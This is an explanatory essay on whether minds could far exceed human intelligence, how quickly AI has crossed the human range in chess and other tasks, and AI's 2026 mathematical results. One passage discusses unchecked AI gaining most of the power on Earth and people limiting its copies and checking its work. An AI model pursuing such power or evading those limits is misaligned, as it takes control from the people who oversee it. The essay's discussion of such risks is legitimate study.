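| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Rank if each adds 1.2 standard deviations | Rank if each improves rank 20-fold |
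|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317,000 | 317,000 |
| 1 | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 670 | 790 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | best in about 150 such professions | 2 |

The two rules give nearly the same estimate after two tenfold increases and very different ones after four. Greenblatt expects the rank rule to work better near the top of the human range and the standard deviation rule to work better beyond it, because Go programs are further ahead of people than the rank rule would predict. Exam scores from models of average human ability can't show which rule is more accurate.

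### Scaling laws

One effect of extra computation on AI models is very regular. Developers train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and measure its errors with a number called the loss. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. As training compute increases, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses one in which

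loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The formula can't hold forever, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word that people choose to write.

An 11% fall in loss can seem small or large, depending on how we describe it. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of one in eight on average, a loss of 3 bits. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss to 2.67 bits and raises the probability from 12.5% to 15.7%, an increase of a quarter. Over a passage of 100 words, these increases multiply, and the model gives the whole passage a probability more than 6 billion times as high. All three figures measure the same improvement, but none of them shows what the model can now do that it couldn't before.

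The effect on useful work depends on the task. If a model's chance of making a mistake at each step falls from 4% to 1%, its chance of completing a five-step task without a mistake rises from 82% to 95%. On a 100-step task, that chance rises from 2% to 37%. A steady fall in errors can therefore look like a slight improvement on short tasks and like a new ability on long ones.

Loss also leaves out what models learn after the first stage of training, for example through reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in ability, so no fixed rule can convert loss into ability.

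*Scaling laws vs individual differences* examines why people differ greatly in what they can do, even though their brains differ less than twofold in size. If brains follow scaling laws similar to those of machine learning models, such a difference in size should barely matter. The differences in ability may be small in absolute terms, and look large because IQ tests leave out the many tasks that almost everyone can do and those that nobody can. They may also come mainly from something other than size, such as harmful mutations that make signals between neurons less reliable.

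The post says the answer probably includes both this second explanation and the possibility that a great many tasks lie just beyond human ability, so that a tiny fall in loss brings many of them within reach. The number of tasks a mind can do might then grow in proportion to its size, even though its loss falls very slowly.

The value of those tasks could grow faster still. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* describes a hypothetical case in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Measured in IQ points, the returns are poor, since each further 20 points requires twice as much hardware as the last. But if a mind 20 points above the cleverest person could solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve, the doubling that produced it would be worth far more than all the earlier ones.

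## Does the gap between mice and humans show that minds could be far above ours?

The best-known picture of the gap between mice and humans comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein close together near the left end, and a long empty stretch to their right. Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same when compared with all possible brain designs. Their brains have the same parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius. He thinks people usually picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with human minds.

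Yudkowsky filled the space above humans in the drawing with imagined minds, such as a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Most of them came from science fiction, and he admitted that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. The drawing illustrates a belief about how far minds could exceed ours, so the evidence for that belief has to come from elsewhere.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006. He told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics seemed to have a similar scale in mind. Their scale spaces the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average person and the college professor evenly, and puts Einstein further right than even a technologically enhanced "transhuman".

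### What does the line measure?

The drawing has no unit. One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out in a comment that people can agree on the order of the points without agreeing on the distances between them. Einstein might be 20% smarter than the reader, three times as smart, or ten times as smart, depending on the scale.

Another commenter, Anna Salamon, distinguished between measuring minds by the design work needed to produce them and by what they can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is much larger than any gap between two people when measured by design work, because evolution took far longer to produce it. This is less clear when we measure accomplishment, especially if we compare two minds by the difference between their inventions rather than the ratio.

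Yudkowsky accepted that the drawing was less obviously right for accomplishments. But he said we can make Einstein's lead as large as we like by choosing the scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He also wanted to compare the abilities behind the accomplishments, because Einstein would have achieved much less with the same brain if he had spent his life locked in an asylum.

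The line could be marked in neurons, though neuron counts don't measure ability. On a logarithmic scale with one centimetre for each order of magnitude, the mouse is 3.1 centimetres to the left of the average person and the chimpanzee half a centimetre. Human brains vary less than twofold in size, so if neuron counts vary about as much, everyone fits within 0.3 centimetres, and the line looks like Yudkowsky's drawing. An ordinary scale looks more like Hofstadter's version. With the average person one metre from zero, the mouse is less than a millimetre from zero, the chimpanzee is at 33 centimetres, and people are spread over tens of centimetres.

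### Three arguments

People use the drawing to support at least three different conclusions, and each needs its own premises.

The argument from variety is that ability differs enormously between animals and we know of no reason why the human level should be the highest possible, so it would be a coincidence if humans were at the top. This supports only the conclusion that more capable minds are possible, and gives no estimate of how much more capable they could be.

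The argument from repetition assumes that people are so far ahead of mice because they have about a thousand times as many neurons, and that the same ratio would have the same effect again. If so, a mind with a thousand times as many neurons as ours, or the equivalent in a machine, would be as far above us as we are above mice.

Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, using much the same parts and without planning ahead. The argument from evolution is that engineers, who can plan, should be able to go further without great trouble if the work doesn't suddenly become harder just above the human level.

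### The equivalent of 86 trillion neurons

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has publicly made a similar argument from repetition. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) predicted an AI "ten thousand times more intelligent" than human wisdom within about ten years, but gave no unit. According to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), he later told South Korea's president that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000. He then applied this ratio between brains to intelligence, saying that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than people, so "we become fish".

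For the mouse–human version, we can work out what a further thousandfold increase would involve. The estimates below use the scaling rule for primates, Herculano-Houzel's figures for energy and Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation:

| Quantity | Human brain | Brain with 1,000 times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 trillion |
| Mass | 1.6 kilograms | 4 tonnes |
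| Energy from food per day | 516 kilocalories | 516,000 kilocalories |
| Time for a signal to cross at 1 metre per second | 0.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

No animal could carry such a brain, which would need as much food as about 250 people. But 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is only a little over twice what the Fugaku supercomputer can perform, or the output of about 220 of Nvidia's B200 chips using 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computers that perform a thousand times as much computation as a human brain already exist. So that much computation doesn't show that a machine has reached the next level.

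The bigger problem is the premise that equal ratios have equal effects. Suppose we put the mouse at 0 and the human at 100 on some scale of ability. These two points don't tell us how ability changed between them or what happens next:

| Gain from each tenfold increase | Total gain from mouse to human | Total gain from the next thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100 | 100 |
| Is half the previous one | 100 | 12.5 |
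| Is twice the previous one | 100 | 800 |

All three patterns fit the mouse and the human exactly. If the gains halve each time, even an infinitely large brain would be at most about 14 points above us. The estimates of standard deviations gained per tenfold increase can't show which pattern is right, because they come mostly from the human range.

Other animals make the premise harder to believe. According to Scientific American, a cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, but cows are no smarter. The claim about intelligence is an impression, not a test result, but it suggests that two of the three orders of magnitude can make little visible difference in some animals. Humans, however, have just three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. A thousandfold increase is more than six triplings, so if each tripling mattered as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans, the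 gap between us and a mind with that increase would be immense. That step may have been unusual, though, because it also led to language and culture.

Progress in AI models suggests a smaller effect. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That improvement was large, but few people would compare it to the difference between a mouse and a person.

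Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms, meaning the way it processes information, rather than in its size. He argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much faster, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If he is right, adding neurons without improving the algorithms might not produce another such gap.

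In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram considers a brain with 100 trillion neurons, close to the 86 trillion calculated above. He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions. It could also keep more in mind at once than the five to seven items people can, follow more deeply nested sentences and control more moving parts. People never managed to fly quadcopters, for example, until computers took over most of the control. Wolfram leaves open whether entirely new abilities would appear, as language did somewhere between cats and people.

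### Was the human brain easy to evolve?

The argument from evolution relies on a different gap from the one in the argument from repetition. Mice are not our ancestors, and the two lineages separated more than 70 million years ago. The rapid change came in the six or seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, when the number of neurons roughly tripled.

Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossil record that each further improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last, although he grants that this is hard to quantify. The growth of the brain is also some evidence against such a slowdown. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. But as our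 ancestors' brains became more efficient, they also became larger. So more thinking must still have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and more neurons must still have helped them think.

Economists know this pattern from lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on light in total because each dollar buys more of it.

This evidence stops at the human level, and there are signs that brain size had levelled off by then. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Difficult births limit the size of a baby's head, but some mothers safely have babies with larger heads than average, so our species doesn't seem to be at that limit. Recent evolution apparently hasn't selected strongly for larger brains. Extra neurons may have stopped adding much thinking, or extra thinking may have stopped leading to more children (the brilliant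 mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had only one).

We also can't safely conclude that intelligence was easy to evolve just because it evolved. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a billion, any beings who evolve to ask the question will live on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky lists this as a bias to correct for. He also thinks that selection for intelligence probably became stronger during human evolution. If so, stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as further improvements became harder.

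The neurons themselves may have changed too. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* describes a study in which Hebrew University researchers used computer models to compare a single human cortical neuron with an artificial network. They found the neuron surprisingly powerful and suggest that the structure of our neurons may help explain human intelligence. If they are right, the premise that neurons stayed the same is partly wrong, but the change still took only a few million years.

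The argument gives some reason to doubt that intelligence has a limit just above the human level. It gives much less reason to think that engineers could build a mind above that level, because evolution could test every small change on whole populations of working animals, whereas an engineer may not know which change to try.

### Are people already universal thinkers?

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist argues that no mind could have ideas beyond us in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He reasons that a brain is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Any other thinking machine is also a computer, so it can differ from a brain only in its software, speed and memory. People can learn new software, and technology can add speed and memory. Deutsch concludes that people and machines can in principle have all the same kinds of thought.

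*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes another argument from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains. Deutsch replies that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is something else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch likens to believing in the supernatural.

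If Deutsch is right, people differ from mice because they crossed a threshold and became able to create explanations. Nobody can cross it twice, so there is no second gap of the same kind, and the argument from repetition fails for this reason too.

But a mind could run any program without understanding what the program does. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't grasp linear algebra but who lives forever, never gets bored and has an endless paper tape. This person could follow simple rules to simulate von Neumann's brain doing linear algebra, and still not understand any of it. He adds that an immortal mouse would be universal in the same sense. Some defenders of Deutsch reply that he means a universal ability to explain, not just to compute. That answers the objection about the mouse, but it means the theory of computation can't prove his claim, because the theory covers only what a machine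 can compute.

Patel also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults in one survey were at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all learn to invent quantum algorithms. Deutsch answered that with so many people, the obstacle must be software, meaning ideas and interests that come largely from their culture, and that they could learn if they wanted to enough. He offered no test that would distinguish this explanation from an ordinary difference in ability.

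Even if he is right about what people could do in principle, speed and memory can be decisive in practice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) estimate the possible difference in speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose a machine needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike. The ratio is then

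1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

A machine thinking 10,000 times faster than a person would do 27 years of thinking in a day. That speed is an estimate of what physics allows. A present-day model that produces 100 tokens per second writes only about 33 times as fast as a person speaks. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that people who were only sped up would not count as superintelligent, and he expected more from better algorithms. But a rival who could think for decades before we reply would have a huge advantage, even if we could eventually follow every step.

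Deutsch's argument is therefore best read as a claim about what we could understand, given enough help. It gives some reason to hope that a much more capable mind could explain itself to us, but doesn't show that we could keep up with it.

### Physical limits on brains and machines

Brains can't keep growing without becoming less efficient. According to Scientific American, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains, leaving less for the parts of neurons that do the computing. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Communication already uses 80% of the human cortex's energy.

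Smaller neurons would be closer together, but their axons can't shrink much further. An axon carries pulses by opening valves called ion channels, and heat can open one at random. When an axon is 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false pulses a second already, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

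Heat is also a problem. By the estimates above, a brain with 86 trillion neurons would produce 1,000 times as much heat as ours but have only about 180 times the surface area, so each square centimetre would have to release more than five times as much heat. Blood can carry heat away, but pumping more of it takes more energy and space.

These limits apply to neurons. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter on science and consciousness, points out that an artificial network doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, grow from a few thousand genes or live on the energy in food. Machines still have physical limits, since transistors also become unreliable as they shrink, until a single misplaced atom can affect how they behave. But engineers can start again with a new design, while evolution has had to keep modifying the same basic parts for more than 500 million years.

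*Brain Efficiency* explains that how much better machines could be depends greatly on whether the brain is already close to the practical limits of efficiency or about six orders of magnitude away. The Landauer limit for a 20-watt brain, 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second, is nearly seven orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's FLOP per second. The room for improvement is smaller than that, because a single FLOP may involve erasing many bits. But even if machines were no more energy-efficient than brains, they could use more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 5 million human brains.

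Davidson and colleagues estimate how far effective compute could rise before AI reaches physical limits. They expect about 13 orders of magnitude from better software, 6 from better chips and 5 from making more chips. The total is 24, or eight successive thousandfold increases. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

Such figures are very uncertain. A critic of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related paper by Davidson and Houlden, objected that its 40 pages of modelling were far more elaborate than the evidence justified. The estimate of how far human learning falls short of the ideal, for example, rests on a few ways a machine might learn better, and an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't be surprising. Still, the limits on brains are no reason to think that machines must stop at the human level.

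### Does more intelligence bring smaller and smaller rewards?

A larger brain might think better and still achieve little more. In Yudkowsky's example, once hunters can reliably outwit a deer, becoming cleverer doesn't help them catch it. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts brains have a hard limit like the speed of light, and that he expects diminishing returns instead.

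For some problems we can calculate how quickly the rewards fall. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. If a computer can handle 50 choices in a day, one that is a thousand times faster can handle only 60, because ten doublings already multiply the work by

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If the work grows with the square of the problem's size instead, the faster computer can handle a problem about 32 times larger. So a thousandfold increase can help a great deal or very little, depending on the task.

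Prediction can be hard in a similar way. Wolfram argues that many systems are "computationally irreducible", which means that no mind, however large, can find out what they will do except by following them step by step. But irreducible systems always contain some regularities, and science advances by finding them. Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could find and use more of these, so it would "reach further", though it could never predict everything.

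One good reply is that better methods often avoid most of the work, as when a planner finds a rule that excludes nearly all the combinations. Another is that small advantages can matter a great deal in competition. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered but defeated much larger societies with modest advantages in technology and planning. Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish, so their victories are a poor measure of what better planning can do. But a company that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals can take most of the profit.

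Diminishing returns therefore weaken the argument from repetition most, because it assumes that the next thousandfold increase will bring as much benefit as the last, whereas the argument from variety assumes only that there will be some further benefit.

### A case where AI doesn't end up far ahead

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post labelled as free speculation, questions whether people are much more intelligent than other animals. Suppose humans are only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but are the only species with an inborn ability to use complex language. The knowledge they built up through language might then be enough to explain cities and spacecraft. The post suggests that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it.

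If so, most of our lead comes from a change that can happen only once. AI might then become considerably more intelligent than people without becoming incomprehensible to them.

One reply is that language is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge. A great scientist may spend years training a student and still fail to produce an equal, whereas a developer can copy an AI model exactly. In the simple model of copying, cutting losses from 1% to 0.01% would eventually give a group another hundred times as many techniques, so better copying can bring the same gain again. But someone still has to invent those techniques, and a group that adds one per generation would need many thousands of generations to accumulate the difference.

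In 2013, Yudkowsky considered arguments for and against diminishing returns from better communication. Going from no shared knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit, so that each later improvement would add less. On the other hand, the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech had, although it only improved an ability people already had.

Another reply is that many fast geniuses would be as powerful as a god. If 10,000 copies of a genius each thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, they could do 100 million years of one genius's work every year, provided they could divide it up. The post's author agrees that unchecked AI would probably end up with most of the power on Earth, but thinks the source of its advantage matters because people could limit how many copies run, what hardware they use and whether they communicate. People might also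 find it easier to check the work of a single copy if it were only somewhat cleverer than they were.

The post's hypothesis is hard to test because no species has human language but otherwise only an orangutan's abilities. Language also depends on the brain, and we don't know whether an animal could have full human language without many of the other abilities people use to learn and reason.

### Which argument survives?

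The argument from variety holds up best, partly because its conclusion is modest. Even Deutsch and *How Smart Are Humans?* accept that machines could exceed us in speed and memory. There is also direct evidence for particular abilities, since programs already play Go better than any person.

The premise that humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent minds possible is stronger than it first appears. Our brains seem to have stopped growing for reasons such as childbirth, energy and the number of children people had, none of which sets a limit on intelligence in general. A commenter at Econlib, an economics website, argues that brain size and the number of neurons devoted to a task already make some difference among people, and that ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range we have seen. We may even be near the bottom of the range of minds that can develop advanced technology,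 because if our ancestors had become capable of it much earlier, they would probably have developed it then.

We can't tell from the argument how far above us another mind could be, how hard it would be to build, or whether it would be better at everything. The argument would be correct whether the best possible mind were only slightly better than von Neumann's or knew so much that people could never catch up. Comparing mice with humans shows that brains made of similar cells can differ enormously in ability, but we can't use the size of that difference to work out how much better than ours a mind could be.

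## Has AI crossed the human range as quickly as the picture implied?

People have also read Yudkowsky's drawing as a forecast. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together and the mouse is far below both, an AI that has climbed from the mouse to the village idiot should need only a little longer to pass Einstein.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) gives the example of someone with an evenly spaced scale in mind, who might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, an AI that reached the chimpanzee's level in 2030 might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Nobody would have time to study an AI of roughly human ability before a much more capable one arrived.

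Neuron counts give a rough version of the same forecast. The number of neurons varies by less than 0.3 orders of magnitude among humans, while the gap between mice and humans is 3.1. If AI moved along this scale at a steady rate, it would cross the human range in about a tenth of the time it took to get from mouse to human. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so it increases by 0.3 orders of magnitude in less than four months.

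The forecast assumes that a short distance between two brains means a short time between two machines, but the drawing doesn't show that. For a while, Go seemed to support this assumption. In September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

### Half a century of computer chess

Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at longer records and found much slower progress. Chess is the clearest case because Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected share of the points is

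1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the points.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2,882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, already played at about 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, at an average of

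(2,902 − 800) ÷ 49 ≈ 43 points a year.

By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, so progress was slightly faster above the human range than within it. Progress varied more within the range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program of 1984 a rating of 1,631, which implies gains of about 31 points a year before then and 58 a year afterwards.

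The starting point is uncertain. The figure of 800 comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1,000 by about 1950. The ratings of people and programs also come from separate lists, which may not match exactly. But no plausible correction would shorten the crossing from five decades to a few months.

Chess is not the only slow case. AI Impacts (2020) gives these times for other tasks:

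| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

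Most of these tasks are games, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cautions that general intelligence may behave differently. AI took by far the least time on the only task in the table that isn't a game, though that task also covers a narrower range.

Readers of Alexander's essay suggested two more reasons not to generalise from games. The first is that early chess programs used a poor method, examining every possible sequence of moves up to a certain length. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes up to 35 times as much work. The programs' search depth therefore grew only slowly and steadily, even as computing power grew enormously. On this view, the 49 years reflect the method more than the width of the human range.

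Alexander replied that this made the pattern more mysterious, and asked why examining millions of moves should so often work about as well as human judgement. Another reader answered that people only arrange contests in which both sides have a chance, so nobody holds a human-versus-computer contest in compiling spreadsheets. This is a good objection to the table, which omits tasks that computers mastered almost at once, like arithmetic.

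### Broken copies of a good design

The games show that a fast crossing isn't inevitable. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues that the forecast was never a valid inference. Its analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones may just have broken fuel tanks, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because the cars already contain nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. A hobbyist's home-made car lacks that design, so even if it is nearly as fast as the slowest car in the yard, it may not catch up with the fastest soon.

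Grace thinks less able people may similarly be imperfect copies of a very good design. If so, the small difference between their brains and a genius's is evidence of how little damage it takes to impair a brain, but not of how hard it is to build a better one. She adds that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one. Machines surpassed the abilities of a dead person long ago, but that was no sign that they would soon surpass those of a living person.

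One reader objected that a dead brain lacks what matters most, the movement of electrical signals. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since two brains can have similar structures and still differ in an important way. The reader also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has designed, so its developers don't have a better version that only needs a simple repair.

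Evolution gives another reason to expect people to differ, however hard brains are to improve. New harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes some of the old ones. The number that people carry settles at

mutations per person = new mutations per generation ÷ share removed per generation.

Suppose each child has one new mutation of this kind, and selection removes 1% of existing ones per generation. People then carry 100 on average. If they inherit them at random, the standard deviation is about 10, so it's common to carry 90 or 110. If these mutations impair thinking, people will differ in ability. The size of the differences depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, and knowing these wouldn't show an engineer how to design a better brain.

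Grace's argument removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't imply a slow one. To find out how fast the crossing is, we have to look at the record of actual machines.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and wanted to reconcile it with Grace's data. He didn't think harmful mutations were enough to do this. They explain why people differ, but not why AI should take decades to get from an average person to Einstein, when that difference still seems vastly smaller than the one between a mouse and an average person.

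Perhaps people use very little of their brains' power for tasks like chess. Catching a ball requires fast and complicated calculation, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She can build a calculator out of the blocks, but an extremely slow one. Chess players may differ mainly in how much of their brains' power they can use for the game. If so, the worst players would be almost as bad as possible, and a program would have to cross the whole range of chess ability.

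Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on seeing and moving, abilities that brains evolved for. If only artificial tasks had a wide human range, self-driving cars should have gone quickly from worse than the worst drivers to better than the best. In 2017, they seemed to have been stuck between the worst and best drivers for some time.

An AI might also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. A self-driving car has very fast reflexes and never gets lost, but may handle ice or an animal on the road badly. Its overall performance could then stay within the human range for years, even though none of its separate abilities did. Alexander accepted that this happens, but was surprised that the average would land in the human range so often. The reader's point about contests also helps explain this, since people mostly compare themselves with machines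 on tasks where the result is close.

His last explanation is that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range really is wide. To illustrate, he made up a "Zoological IQ":

| Mind | Zoological IQ |
|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 |
| Village idiot | 50 |
| Average person | 100 |
| Einstein | 200 |

On this scale, 150 of the 190 points between a mouse and Einstein lie within the human range. Suppose an AI project takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and continues to gain 4 points a year. It needs another 45 years to reach Einstein, including 37.5 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

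The result depends as much on the assumption of steady gains as on the scale. The same project doubled its score in the two and a half years it took to get from the mouse to the chimpanzee. If the score keeps doubling at that rate, it will go from 50 to 200 in five years. So the project could cross even a wide human range fairly quickly.

Alexander had little evidence for the numbers. He noted that brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That 450 cc range is nearly as wide as the gap of about 550 cc between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's, but volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's IQ scores. Alexander expected most harmful mutations to make brains less efficient without making them smaller, which would make the range of ability wider than the range of volume.

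He also drew the uncomfortable conclusion, much like the argument from evolution, that intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but could then be made larger by adding more hydrogen. So AI could cross a wide human range slowly and steadily, or it could become much faster partway through.

### Yudkowsky's concession

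In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he pointed out that AI had needed less than 7% of its 75-year history to cover it:

0.07 × 75 ≈ 5 years.

He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that he had won a bet with his peers on this question.

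Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He called the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being very wrong about how AI would develop. Another participant asked what evidence he meant, since the 2008 essay was about how big the differences in intelligence can be and didn't say how long AI would take to cross them. Shlegeris accepted this, said he had been sloppy, and agreed with the essay's main point.

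Yudkowsky then told him that he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky agreed that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He said he hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's, and hadn't thought either of them was discussing that.

So the slow crossing is evidence against the forecast, but not against the argument that much more capable minds are possible. In Grace's rocket car example, you can't infer the highest speed a car could reach from the range of speeds in the yard.

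In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky predicted a sudden jump to AI far smarter than anything else. He defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. Five years is much slower than that, but much faster than the 49 years it took in chess.

The figure of 7% makes the forecast look better than it was. It is close to the tenth expected from neuron counts, but any recent five-year period is a small share of 75 years, and researchers had very little computing power for most of those years. The number of years matters more than the share for anyone who has to respond. In five years, companies can sell several generations of models, researchers can study how they fail, and governments can pass laws, none of which they could do between 1 and 2 January.

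### Does human text hold models near the human level?

Some defenders of the original picture say that the way developers train language models slowed AI's crossing of the human range. The models learn by predicting text that people wrote. Ordinary human writing is easy to collect in huge amounts, so a model quickly reaches something like ordinary human ability. Examples of brilliant reasoning are much scarcer, so further progress takes more work. On this view, an AI that didn't learn by imitating people might still go through the human range very quickly.

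Models may also make up for weaker reasoning with knowledge. Claude Opus 4's training text would take a person an estimated 285,000 years to read. If each further gain in ability requires much more knowledge, a model could spend a long time in the human range, even if a small improvement in reasoning would have taken it straight through.

Critics replied that there was no slowdown to explain, because measured performance had kept rising steadily as developers added computation, and the length of tasks models could complete was growing at least as fast after 2023 as before. The defenders answered that they were comparing progress within a single training run with the progress that came after it. A training run takes a model from random output to roughly human ability within months, with no new ideas along the way, while each later improvement has taken people years of research.

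We can partly test the theory. If human text is the limit, models should surpass people fastest where they can learn from something other than human text. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer automatically, so reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution that no person has written down. AI advanced most dramatically in mathematics in 2026. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler view that some tasks suit computers better than others.

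### The record in 2026

Language models barely reasoned until late 2024. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models then settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, and also published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many hard problems, computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers than standard methods give.

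On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

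Few people expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve this or any other unsolved Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

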